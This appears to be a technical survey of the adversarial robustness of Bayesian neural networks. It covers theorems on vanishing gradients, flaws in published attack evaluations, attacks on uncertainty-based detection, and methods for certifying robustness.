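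From 2017 onwards, a series of papers claimed that BNNs resist attacks without having seen any during training. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Attacking Bayes* and found BNNs about as easy to fool as ordinary networks. The two theorems that seemed to support the claim are much weaker than they first appear.

### Gal and Smith's two conditions

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, consider a classifier with two labels whose probabilities change continuously with the input. They call a prediction confident if one label gets a probability above, say, 90%. An adversarial example is then either a "garbage" input, far from all the training data, that still gets a confident prediction, or a small alteration that turns a confident prediction of one label into a confident prediction of the other.

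One condition is that the network fits the data perfectly and has the right symmetries. Every network in the average must assign probability exactly 1 to the correct label of every training input. If a change such as shifting an image sideways never affects the true label, it must not affect the network's output either. The network is then right about every training input and every transformed version of it.

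The other condition is that uncertainty rises quickly away from those inputs. Gal and Smith measure uncertainty by how much the sampled networks disagree:

$$I = H\big[\text{averaged prediction}\big]-\text{average of }H\big[\text{each network's prediction}\big]$$

Here H is the entropy, or spread, of a prediction. If half the networks give one label a probability of 1 and the other half give the other label a probability of 1, the averaged prediction is 50:50 and I is 1 bit, the maximum. If every network predicts 50:50, as they might for a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, the averaged prediction is the same but I is zero. The averaged prediction stays confident within a ball around each training input. Outside all these balls, I must exceed the entropy of a 90:10 prediction, about 0.47 bits.

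Inside a ball, the prediction has the same label as the training input at its centre. Outside the balls, the averaged prediction has an entropy of at least I, so neither label can reach a probability of 90%. Therefore, no input can be an adversarial example of either kind.

The symmetries are meant to keep the classifier from being safe but useless. Gal and Smith illustrate this with points on two concentric spheres, each labelled by the sphere it lies on. Other researchers had trained an ordinary network on 50 million such points and still found adversarial examples on the spheres. A BNN that meets only the uncertainty condition has no adversarial examples, but it is uncertain almost everywhere. If its predictions are also unaffected by rotation, it needs only one training point per sphere to classify both spheres correctly.

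Real networks don't meet these conditions exactly. Gal and Smith say that their proof is not an existence proof, and that the symmetries of real data are very difficult to define. A continuous classifier that confidently predicts each label somewhere can't strictly meet the uncertainty condition, because its confidence would have to jump at the edge of each ball. The proof still works if the condition requires only that the averaged prediction isn't confident outside the balls. But the theorem then comes close to restating its premises, since a classifier that is confident only near the training data, where it is right, is never confidently wrong. Gal and Smith note that a nearest-neighbour classifier that rejects distant inputs also qualifies, although it rejects many ordinary inputs.

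The conclusion is also much weaker than the worst-case standard, because the theorem doesn't set a minimum size for the balls. If their radius is 0.01 and the attacker can move an input by 0.3, the attacker may be able to push every input into the "don't know" region. That is tolerable if there are few enough uncertain cases for a person to check. But in that region, the theorem doesn't protect a spam filter that must either deliver or block each message.

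Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on how fast uncertainty rises. Gal and Smith tested this on artificial digits, using a BNN sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most accurate method available. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2 flipped the labels of 32% of images, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. Random noise of the same size flipped 23% of the BNN's labels, so the attack was only slightly more effective than noise. However, this was a weak test, because the attack computed each gradient from a single, newly drawn network rather than from the averaged prediction.

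Gal and Smith also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates a BNN by randomly switching off parts of one network during prediction. It had "holes", regions far from the training data where it was confident and HMC was not. They searched for these holes without using gradients and produced garbage images that a dropout network classified with over 90% confidence 76% of the time, though they generated only 15 images. They concluded that BNNs need better approximations to the posterior.

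### Why the averaged gradient vanishes

The other theorem concerns the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that real data occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. For example, an MNIST image has 784 pixels, but very few combinations of brightness values look like a digit.

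With unlimited data and an unlimited number of units, a fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so any remaining gradient must point away from it. The data don't constrain the network in that direction. For every network whose output rises as the input leaves the surface, another fits the data equally well but its output falls at the same rate. If the posterior gives both the same weight, their gradients cancel, leaving no gradient for an attack to follow.

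The cancellation needs more than the existence of a mirror image for every network, because the posterior must also weight the two equally. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the 2020 result as a conjecture on this point and prove it under more specific assumptions. Their proof uses the fact that a BNN with independent normal priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, and its average prediction has a simple form:

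$$\bar f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

The coefficients $a_i$ depend only on the training data. The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. For a standard fully connected network, $K(x, x_i)$ depends on $x$ only through the dot products $x\cdot x$ and $x\cdot x_i$.

Suppose that all the data lie in a flat subspace, such as a plane through the origin. Take a point x in the plane and move it a distance t in a direction v at right angles to the plane, where v has length 1. Since v is perpendicular to x and to every training input,

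$$(x+tv)\cdot x_i=x\cdot x_i,\qquad (x+tv)\cdot(x+tv)=x\cdot x+t^2.$$

The average prediction therefore depends on t only through t², so its slope at t = 0 is zero. Bortolussi and colleagues reach the same conclusion by differentiating the kernel, and extend it to classification.

The result rests on several premises:

- The network is infinitely wide. Real networks can only approach this.
- The data lie in a flat subspace. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are practically always black, which fits, but the set of digits as a whole is surely curved. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because for many kernels only nearby training points matter.
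- The defender averages over the exact posterior. With a finite number of samples or a variational approximation, some gradient remains.
- The network has almost no loss on the data surface. Otherwise a gradient along the surface remains, and an attacker can use it.

Even if all of these hold, only the average over the networks is flat. The individual networks still have steep gradients in different directions, so each one may be easy to fool. Both papers state that the theorem covers only attacks that use gradients.

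The cancellation occurs in practice, at least in simple cases. In one experiment, Bortolussi and colleagues placed the data on a straight line in the plane and measured the average slope at right angles to it. With 512 hidden units, the slope was 0.013 for an HMC network and 0.123 for an ordinary one. Width alone also reduced the slope, which was 0.434 for an ordinary network with 16 units.

### A zero gradient and a nearby error

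A gradient describes a function only in the immediate neighbourhood of a point. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a probability of

$$p(t)=0.9-10\,t^2$$

after an alteration of size t. The slope is −20t, which is zero at t = 0. But the probability is 0.8 at t = 0.1 and 0.5 at t = 0.2, and beyond that the classifier gives the wrong label. If the attacker's radius is 0.3, the correct label's probability can fall to zero. This curve is fully compatible with the theorem, because it depends on t only through t².

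FGSM fails on this classifier because the gradient at the input is zero, so the attack leaves the input unchanged. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the permitted set. If that point is at t = 0.01, the slope there is −0.2, and PGD can follow it until the label changes.

To rule out errors within a radius, a defender needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change anywhere inside it. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance, a probability that starts flat can fall by at most Mt²/2 over a distance t. In the example, M is 20, so this bound gives the true safe distance of 0.2. The vanishing-gradient theorem gives no value for M.

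There are also reasons to doubt the protection against FGSM. A real BNN averages perhaps 100 networks, so its gradient is small but not zero. Carbone and colleagues point out that FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so an attack can succeed with a tiny gradient if its signs are meaningful. Infinitely wide networks may also be vulnerable. In the theorem, these networks are Gaussian processes, and Feng and colleagues cite 2018 work that successfully attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier.

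### Errors in the published tests

The theorem didn't show how real networks behave under attack, so Carbone and colleagues tested some. With a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, their HMC network kept 96.0% accuracy under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD. A network trained by variational inference kept 93.6% and 93.8%.

Moving every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%, so random changes did more damage than PGD, which searches for damaging ones. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished. It should also have raised doubts about the 97.0% as a guide to worst-case accuracy, because it meant that PGD wasn't finding the worst permitted change.

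Feng and colleagues examined the published code for these experiments and found three faults.

The code applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and standard attack software applies it because the software is written for networks that output scores. A BNN has to average probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. A second softmax flattens the prediction. With ten labels, a probability of 1 for one label becomes e/(e + 9), or about 0.23, and each of the others rises from 0 to 0.085. This distorts the loss that the attack uses and so weakens the attack.

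The raw scores were also so large that the calculation overflowed, and the gradient came out as exactly zero for a large share of the images. This is gradient masking, where a model looks secure because the attacker's gradients carry no information. Here it was caused by computer arithmetic, not by cancellation across the posterior. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network. This is a fair test because an attacker can use any calculation to find an alteration that fools the real model.

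The third fault was that the code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of attacking the averaged prediction. To see the difference, let $p_s$ be the probability that network s gives to the correct label and $L_s=-\log p_s$ its loss. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is

$$\nabla_x\Big[-\log\frac1S\sum_s p_s\Big]=\sum_s\frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\,\nabla_x L_s,$$

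so networks that are still right get most of the weight. Simple averaging gives every network the same weight and wastes effort on networks that are already wrong.

Suppose three networks assign the correct label probabilities of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.95, which average 0.64. One alteration to the input lowers the first probability to 0.0001, which raises the average loss by 1.54 but leaves the averaged probability at 0.63. A second alteration instead lowers the other two probabilities to 0.5. This raises the average loss by only 0.43, but the averaged probability falls to 0.34, so if there are only two labels, the predicted label changes. An attacker who maximises the average loss would choose the first alteration, which leaves the prediction correct.

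After the corrections, accuracy under PGD fell from the published 97.0% to 2.19% for the HMC network and from 93.8% to 0.07% for the variational network. Under FGSM, the HMC network's accuracy was 11.6% and the variational network's was 51.5%.

Fixing the code accounts for only part of this drop. Feng and colleagues also used a radius of 0.3, three times the original, and 40 attack steps instead of 15. The comparison shows that these networks aren't robust by the usual MNIST standard, but not how they would have done under a correct attack at a radius of 0.1.

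Other re-evaluations kept the radius the same. For a BNN trained with a penalty to improve robustness, the original code attacked a single randomly chosen network and used a step size of 10,000, which is far too large. Correcting the attack at a radius of 0.16 lowered accuracy from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD and from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM. Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the code for a BNN designed for certification. That BNN's apparent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, was 40% at a radius of 0.1, but they expect a correct attack to lower it to about 6%.

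Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theory behind the vanishing gradient. They write that it does not seem to explain what happens in experiments.

A later version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues reports lower accuracies, for a network with one hidden layer and a radius of 0.1 on MNIST:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 33.4% |
| BNN, variational inference | 97.4% | 50.8% |
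| BNN, HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% |

This is the best remaining evidence for some natural robustness at small radii, but it has weaknesses. The attacks still average the gradients of the separate networks. The HMC network also makes over five times as many errors on clean digits as the ordinary one, so it may simply be a smoother function that fits the data less closely. Feng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BNNs in which narrower priors on the weights gave more robust but less accurate networks.

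Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that doesn't need gradients, and again found BNNs harder to fool than ordinary networks. ZOO estimates the slope of the loss by querying the model with slightly changed inputs, so a flat or saturated prediction would hinder it too.

### Comparison with an ordinary network

Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs and compared them with an ordinary network of the same design. The table shows results for a four-layer network, with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. Function-space variational inference, a newer method, approximates the distribution of the network's outputs instead of its weights.

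| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Variational inference | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3% | 41.9% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The ordinary network did slightly better than every BNN under PGD, though the differences are too small to matter. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and a radius of 8/255, accuracy fell to between 4.2% and 5.3% for the BNNs and to 4.7% for the ordinary network, all below the 10% expected from random guessing.

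At radii this large, nearly every network that hasn't trained on attacks fails, so BNNs could have an advantage at smaller radii that the table doesn't show. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of smaller radii, varying the priors, the learning rate and the length of training, and found no marked advantage for BNNs. Accuracy at small radii depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed. This is another reason for caution about the table from Bortolussi and colleagues, which compares only one network of each kind on each dataset.

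None of these networks has the exact posterior, so a BNN that did might still resist attacks. Even the HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, learned from 10,000 images and used 100 samples, after discarding another 100. Izmailov and colleagues used vastly more computation to sample a posterior properly. Feng and colleagues accept that larger HMC networks remain an open question, but they cite a 2021 thesis that also found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one. A defence that works only with an exact posterior would also be of little use in practice.

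### Rejecting uncertain inputs

A BNN might still be useful if its uncertainty could reveal an attack. The defender could then refuse to classify any input with an uncertain prediction, as Gal and Smith's theorem suggests. But a 2022 result by Florian Tramèr shows that, in one sense, detecting altered inputs is no easier than classifying them correctly.

Suppose a system never rejects a clean input, and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within ε of a clean one. Someone could turn it into a robust classifier that never rejects. When an attacker has moved an input by up to ε/2, the new classifier would search all the points within ε/2 of that input for one that the system accepts, and return the system's label for it. The search always succeeds, because the clean input is one such point. Any point it finds is within ε of the clean input, so the label is correct. The search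 would take far too long in practice, but near-perfect detection at one radius still implies that robust classification is possible at half that radius. Robust classification has proved hard, so claims of such detection deserve suspicion.

In 2018, Smith and Gal reported that uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout could help detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax in this code too, and two other faults. The network's normalisation layers were still in training mode, so its output for one image depended on the other images in the batch. Because clean, noisy and attacked images were in separate batches, the output could have revealed which type an image was. The code also clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they ranged from 0 to 255, which made these images nearly identical. After the corrections, detection was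 no better than chance.

To test detection on their own networks, Feng and colleagues designed an attack called PGD+ that targets both the label and the uncertainty:

1. Take 40 PGD steps away from the label that the BNN predicts, until the prediction is wrong.
2. Take another 40 steps from there to lower the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, staying within the permitted radius of the original image.

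The attacker doesn't need to know the true label. The attack works because the uncertainty, like the loss, is a smooth function of the input, so the attacker can follow its gradient just as easily.

Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, discarded the most uncertain ones, and averaged the accuracy on the remainder over all discard rates from 0 to 99%. If every attacked image is misclassified and every clean one is right, a perfect detector scores about 85%, discarding at random scores 50%, and a detector that always discards the clean images first scores about 15%. (The paper gives 87.5% and 12.5%, which would be right if accuracy changed in a straight line as images are discarded.)

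Under PGD+ on MNIST, the function-space network scored 17.5%, the standard variational network 20.3% and the dropout network 27.3%. Their uncertainty was lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so rejecting uncertain inputs made the defender worse off. Ordinary PGD, which doesn't target uncertainty, was enough to push all three well below 50%. The HMC network scored 60.2%, which suggests that accurate inference preserves some ability to detect attacks, but it scored only 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

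Random noise as large as the attack's radius barely affected any of the scores on MNIST. A defender who tested a rejection rule only with noisy images would conclude that it worked.

BNNs are also popular for spotting inputs that don't belong to any category, such as a picture of a shoe sent to a digit recogniser. Feng and colleagues altered the clothing pictures to lower the networks' uncertainty about them and left the digits unchanged. On the same scale, the HMC network's score fell from 83.9% to 47.2%, and the other three networks' scores fell to 20% or less. The defender would have rejected most of the genuine digits and accepted the clothes.

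### Steering the whole prediction

Like poisoning, evasion can change a defender's decision without changing the most probable label. If blocking a legitimate email is again ten times as bad as delivering spam, the filter should block a message only if its probability of being spam exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A spammer who lowers that probability from 95% to 90% gets the message delivered, even though spam is still the most probable label.

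Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, turn this idea into a general method. Their simpler attack targets any quantity that the defender computes as an average over the posterior predictive distribution, such as a mean or an expected utility. If μ(x') is the quantity's value for the altered input and G* is the value the attacker wants, the attacker solves

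$$\min_{x'\in A_\varepsilon(x)}\big(\mu(x')-G^*\big)^2.$$

The gradient is 2(μ − G*)∇μ, a product of two averages. The attacker estimates the two averages from separate random draws, because using the same draws for both would bias the result.

The more ambitious attack steers the entire distribution. The attacker chooses a target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and looks for the permitted input that brings the defender's prediction closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gradient is now

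$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big[\nabla_{x'}p(y\mid x',\theta)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big[p(y\mid x',\theta)\big]}\right].$$

Estimating the ratio's numerator and denominator from a finite number of sampled networks biases the result, and the bias shrinks only as more networks are sampled. Arce and colleagues avoid this bias with a multilevel method. They write the exact answer as a rough estimate plus an infinite series of corrections, each obtained by doubling the number of sampled networks. The attacker computes a few randomly chosen corrections and divides each by its probability of being chosen, which gives the right answer on average. The attacker only needs to be able to sample from the model.

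In one example, a winery reports slightly altered measurements to an agency that predicts wine quality with a small BNN. The winery aims for a predictive distribution with double the original mean and four times the original variance. When the alterations were limited to a Euclidean radius of 0.7, the attack raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to over 90%.

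For classification, Arce and colleagues attacked a small variational BNN trained on MNIST, using images of letters as unfamiliar inputs. Without an attack, the BNN was much more uncertain about letters than about digits. Changing the digit images by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, equivalent to shifting every pixel by about 0.02, raised the BNN's uncertainty about them so much that it was nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Making the BNN confident about letters was harder, but a change of the same size almost erased the difference in uncertainty between letters and digits. Raising uncertainty is a serious attack in itself, because a defender who sends uncertain cases to human reviewers could end up sending them everything.

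These attacks are less effective if most of the uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. In a linear model with many training records, the parameters are known almost exactly, and changing the input can't affect the noise. An attacker can manipulate the uncertainty more when data are scarce, which is also when a Bayesian method is most useful.

Keeping the model secret doesn't help much either. In another attack on the wine model, the winery tried to raise the expected value of a bottle from about 1.4 to 3, with changes limited to a radius of 0.5. An attacker who didn't know the network's architecture did nearly as well as one who knew everything. An attacker with a third of the training data missed the target by 0.73, and one who knew only the seven most informative of the eleven measurements missed by 0.43. Only the attacker restricted to the seven least informative measurements largely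 failed, missing by 1.36.

### Testing a randomised model

Feng and colleagues drew up seven rules for testing BNNs, mostly from the mistakes they had found:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, not the average of the losses.
2. Make sure that the code applies softmax only once.
3. Fix the normalisation layers during testing, but leave random components such as dropout switched on.
4. Watch the size of the gradients during the attack. If they vanish, suspect a numerical problem.
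5. Increase the radius until the model breaks. If it doesn't, look for masked gradients, and try attacking a few fixed networks from the posterior.
6. If PGD fails, use a stronger set of attacks such as AutoAttack.
7. Design the attack for the whole system, including any rule for rejecting inputs.

The fifth rule is particularly useful because the highest possible accuracy is known in advance. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Any classifier that gives a fixed answer to each image must then give them all the same label, so with ten equally common digits its accuracy can't exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack isn't working properly.

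An attack on a randomised model also has to allow for the randomness. If the defender draws new networks for every prediction, an alteration designed for one draw may fail on the next, so the attacker has to average over several draws at each step, as Lee and Kim did against DiffPure. Feng and colleagues used only ten draws per step, which was enough to defeat BNNs that predicted from 100. They cite a 2019 finding that a BNN trained on attacks lost much of its apparent robustness when the attacker averaged over draws.

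Some claims that BNNs are robust come from tests whose attacks were designed against a different network. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, designed their attacks against an ordinary network and then showed the altered images to BNNs. On German traffic signs, PGD with a radius of 0.1 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 2.4%, while the BNNs' accuracy stayed between 73% and 79%. This fairly measures resistance to attacks made for another model. But the study did not test the altered images on a second ordinary network, which might have done just as well, because alterations tend to work best on the network they were made for.

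Some newer papers still rely on weak tests. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) presents a BNN that needs little more computation than a single network, but it bases its claim of improved robustness on FGSM alone. In Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the function-space BNN was far more accurate than the ordinary network under FGSM (43.9% against 24.0%), but barely more accurate under PGD (5.2% against 4.7%).

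*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares priors on a small breast cancer dataset. It applies FGSM, a one-step attack, to each of 100 sampled networks separately and then combines the outcomes. The results therefore show how well the individual networks resist that attack, not how secure their averaged prediction is. By contrast, Arce and colleagues included both PGD+ and an attack on uncertainty when they tested their adversarially trained BNNs.

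## Certificates for Bayesian models against every small perturbation

Feng and colleagues used attacks to show that ordinary BNNs are easy to fool. To show that a BNN is safe, a defender needs a certificate, which is a proof that no change to the input within a stated radius alters the classification.

A robustness proof for an ordinary network must cover every permitted input. A proof for a BNN must also account for uncertain weights, and it requires a definition of "robust" that applies to a distribution of networks.

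### Robust networks and robust averages

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines two properties that concern an input $x$, its correct label $y$ and the set $A_\varepsilon(x)$ of permitted alterations.

**Probabilistic robustness** is the posterior probability that a sampled network is right on every permitted alteration:

$$P_{\text{rob}}(x)=\Pr_{\theta\mid D}\big[f_\theta(x')=y\ \text{ for every } x'\in A_\varepsilon(x)\big]$$

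**Decision robustness** holds if the averaged prediction is right on every permitted alteration:

$$\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big[p(c\mid x',\theta)\big]=y\quad\text{for every } x'\in A_\varepsilon(x)$$

Neither property implies the other. Suppose a BNN consists of three equally likely networks. Each gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, except in a small region where it gives 0.1, and the three regions don't overlap. At most one network is wrong on any given input, so the average probability of the correct label is at least (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or 0.63. The BNN's prediction is therefore always right, but the probabilistic robustness is zero because each network is wrong somewhere.

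Suppose there are two labels, and 60% of the networks give the correct label a probability of 0.55 everywhere. The other 40% fall to 0.05 at one permitted input. Probabilistic robustness is 60%, but the average probability of the correct label at that input is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35, so the BNN misclassifies it.

A stricter test for each network connects the two properties. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) defines a network as safe only if it gives the correct label a probability above a threshold a on every permitted input. The averaged probability of the correct label is then at least a times the share of safe networks. If 60% of networks are safe at a = 0.9, the average stays above 0.54, which is more than half, so the predicted label can't change. At a = 0.55, the same share guarantees an average of only 0.33.

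Most BNNs classify by averaging, so decision robustness is usually the property that matters. Probabilistic robustness is more relevant if the defender draws one network at random for each input. An attack then succeeds with probability at most 1 − $P_{\text{rob}}$, provided the draw doesn't depend on the attack. If the attacker can't see which network was drawn, the attack may succeed much less often than this bound allows. In the three-network example, $P_{\text{rob}}$ is zero, but any single alteration makes only one of the three networks misclassify.

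### Intervals for inputs and weights

Checking even one network against every permitted input is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. A BNN usually contains infinitely many networks. The 2023 paper therefore computes lower and upper bounds on both properties:

1. Draw a network from the posterior and build a box around it by letting each weight vary by a chosen margin.
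2. Pass the intervals for the inputs and the weights through the network together. This gives output intervals that hold for every network in the box and every permitted input.
3. Compute the posterior mass of the box, meaning the probability that a network drawn from the posterior lies inside it.
4. Repeat with more boxes and combine the results, assuming the worst about all networks outside them.

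The second step is called interval bound propagation. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. When a weight and its input each lie in an interval, their smallest and largest products occur at the ends of those intervals. If the weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the input between −0.1 and 0.2, the four products of end points are −0.05, −0.07, 0.10 and 0.14, so the product lies between −0.07 and 0.14. Adding up all the lower ends and, separately, all the upper ends gives an interval for the total. Applying the unit's function to that interval gives an interval for the unit's output, which is passed to the next layer.

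The resulting intervals are always valid but often much too wide, because the calculation allows for every unit reaching its worst value at once. The units share the same input and may never do so together. Linear bound propagation encloses each unit's output between two sloping lines instead of two constants, which usually gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

For probabilistic robustness, a box is safe if even its worst output favours the correct label, and the total mass of the safe boxes is a lower bound. For an upper bound, Wicker and colleagues attack each sampled network with FGSM or PGD. The box around that network is unsafe if every network in it misclassifies the altered input, and the bound is 1 minus the total mass of the unsafe boxes.

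For decision robustness, let $m_i$ be the mass of box $J_i$, and make sure that the boxes don't overlap. Then for every permitted x',

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big[p(y\mid x',\theta)\big]\;\ge\;\sum_i m_i\min_{\substack{z\in A_\varepsilon(x)\\ \theta\in J_i}}p(y\mid z,\theta)\;+\;0\times\Big(1-\sum_i m_i\Big).$$

Suppose two boxes have posterior masses of 0.5 and 0.4, and the lowest probabilities of the correct label inside them are 0.9 and 0.7. The uncovered 10% of the posterior counts as zero, so the bound is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.73. Since this is more than half, no other label can have a higher probability.

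The same bound can certify decisions where one kind of error is worse than another, such as blocking an email only if its spam probability exceeds about 91%. A bound of 0.73 is too low to certify that decision. Any set of networks that leaves 10% of the posterior uncovered gives a bound of at most 0.9, which is also too low.

A more serious weakness for BNNs is that the formula finds the worst input separately for each box, whereas an attacker has to choose one input for all of them. In the three-network example, each network has a minimum of 0.1, so the bound is 0.1 even though the average never falls below 0.63. The bound therefore ignores the robustness gained when networks fail on different inputs, which was the main reason to expect averaging to help. Splitting the permitted inputs into smaller regions and bounding each one separately would capture this benefit, but would take far more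 computation.

### Posterior mass with many weights

Covering the posterior of a large network with boxes is also difficult. If a variational posterior gives each weight an independent normal distribution, the mass of a box is the product, over all weights, of the probability that the weight falls in its interval. An interval of three standard deviations on either side of the mean contains 99.73% of the probability for one weight. For 1,000 weights the product is about 7%, and for 471,000 it is about $10^{-553}$. To cover half the posterior of the larger network with a single box, each interval would have to extend about 4.8 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Wider weight intervals cover more of the posterior but give wider output intervals, which loosen the bounds.

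Wicker and colleagues tested their method on several tasks, including a collision-avoidance system of 40 small BNNs that advises an aircraft which way to turn when another approaches. They divided all possible inputs into 1.8 million regions and certified 74% of them as safe (probabilistic robustness above 98%) and 21% as unsafe (below 5%). The system was 92% accurate, so roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. The advice to turn sharply left or right was the least reliable, perhaps because the training data contained fewer examples of it.

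On MNIST, with a network of 128 hidden units, the average lower bound for the correct digit stayed above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.075 per pixel. The certificates also covered the network's uncertainty on pictures of clothing. On average, they guaranteed that no change of up to 0.06 per pixel would make the network more than 40% confident in any digit, but at 0.10 they could guarantee nothing.

The largest network had 471,000 parameters and distinguished two kinds of German traffic sign in colour images. With a radius of 2/255, the method certified 53.8% of 250 test images as correctly classified, taking about 34 seconds for each certificate. The network had been specially trained for robustness and was only 72% accurate (the paper also gives 74%). Without that training it reached 98%, but the method couldn't certify any images. The method also certified that the specially trained network was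 uncertain about 398 of 400 images of random noise, but a network that always gave both classes a probability of 50% would pass the same test on every image.

These results are hard to reconcile with the formula for posterior mass. The traffic-sign certificates used three boxes with a margin of three standard deviations, which should cover almost none of a variational posterior over 471,000 weights. The collision-avoidance certificates used five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. Even for 5,000 weights, the number the paper gives, such boxes cover less than $10^{-26}$ of the posterior, yet the paper reports lower bounds above 0.98. Either the margins were much wider than stated, or the calculation measured posterior mass differently. If it assigned all the probability to the sampled boxes, the certificates hold only for the networks in those boxes, not for the whole posterior.

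The figures may still be close to the truth, since 100 runs of PGD on one MNIST image never pushed the averaged prediction outside the computed bounds. But a certificate is supposed to make this kind of evidence unnecessary.

Wicker and colleagues describe scale as the main limitation. The required computation and the looseness of the bounds both grow with the square of the number of neurons in successive layers, and on MNIST the gap between the bounds widened as networks became deeper or wider. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) improved the search for safe weights by using the network's gradient to guide a step-by-step expansion of boxes. The resulting bounds on probabilistic robustness were up to 40% tighter on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Batten and colleagues also explain that the most exact methods for ordinary networks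 can't be applied directly because they require linear equations, while uncertain weights multiply each other from layer to layer and produce polynomials.

### The posterior in use

These proofs all concern the approximate posterior that the defender computed, not the exact one. This is an advantage for security, because the attacker also faces the approximate model. The vanishing-gradient theorem, by contrast, requires the exact posterior, which nobody can compute. But a probabilistic robustness of 98% means only that 98% of the approximate distribution is safe. If that distribution poorly matches the true posterior, the figure is not a justified degree of belief.

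The calculation is much simpler for HMC, which represents the posterior as a finite list of sampled networks, so the defender can shrink each box to a single point. With 100 samples, each network has a mass of 1/100, and together they account for all of the mass. The certificate covers the average of exactly those 100 networks, which is also what the defender uses to classify.

A defender with a variational posterior can do the same by drawing the networks once and keeping them. This turns the BNN into a fixed ensemble, so the proof no longer needs intervals for the weights. The defender loses only the claim about the continuous distribution, which the deployed classifier never averages over exactly. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the networks, since it covers white-box attacks.

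### Sound and statistical bounds

A sound bound always holds, while a statistical bound holds with probability 1 − δ, for a small δ chosen in advance. Earlier methods for BNNs sampled networks and checked each one to get statistical bounds on probabilistic robustness.

Suppose a defender draws 1,000 networks and can determine for each whether any permitted alteration fools it. By a standard inequality, the share of networks that no alteration fools is within about 5 percentage points of the true probabilistic robustness, with a probability of at least 99%. The remaining risk, at most 1%, is that the sample is unrepresentative. Because the check covers every permitted alteration, this risk doesn't depend on which one the attacker chooses.

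Wicker and colleagues argue that statistical bounds may not be enough where safety is critical, but this seems too strict, because the defender can reduce δ, the risk of a false bound, without sampling more networks. With the same 1,000 networks, widening the margin from about 5 percentage points to 8.5 lowers δ to one in a million. The number of networks required doesn't depend on how many weights each has, whereas the mass of a box shrinks exponentially with the number of weights. Statistical bounds therefore seem more practical for large BNNs, although verifying each sampled network is still difficult.

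A sound certificate for the posterior doesn't fully guarantee each prediction if the defender samples new networks every time. The average over a few samples can differ from the average over the whole posterior, so the defender still needs a statistical bound.

The same notation can describe a model that is random by design. *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) studies variational autoencoders, the type of generative model that ABS uses for each digit. The encoder turns an input into a distribution over a short list of numbers z, and the decoder turns a sample of z into an output. The method finds a box of values for z that contains at least 1 − δ of the probability for every input the attacker is permitted to choose. It then bounds the decoder's error over that box.

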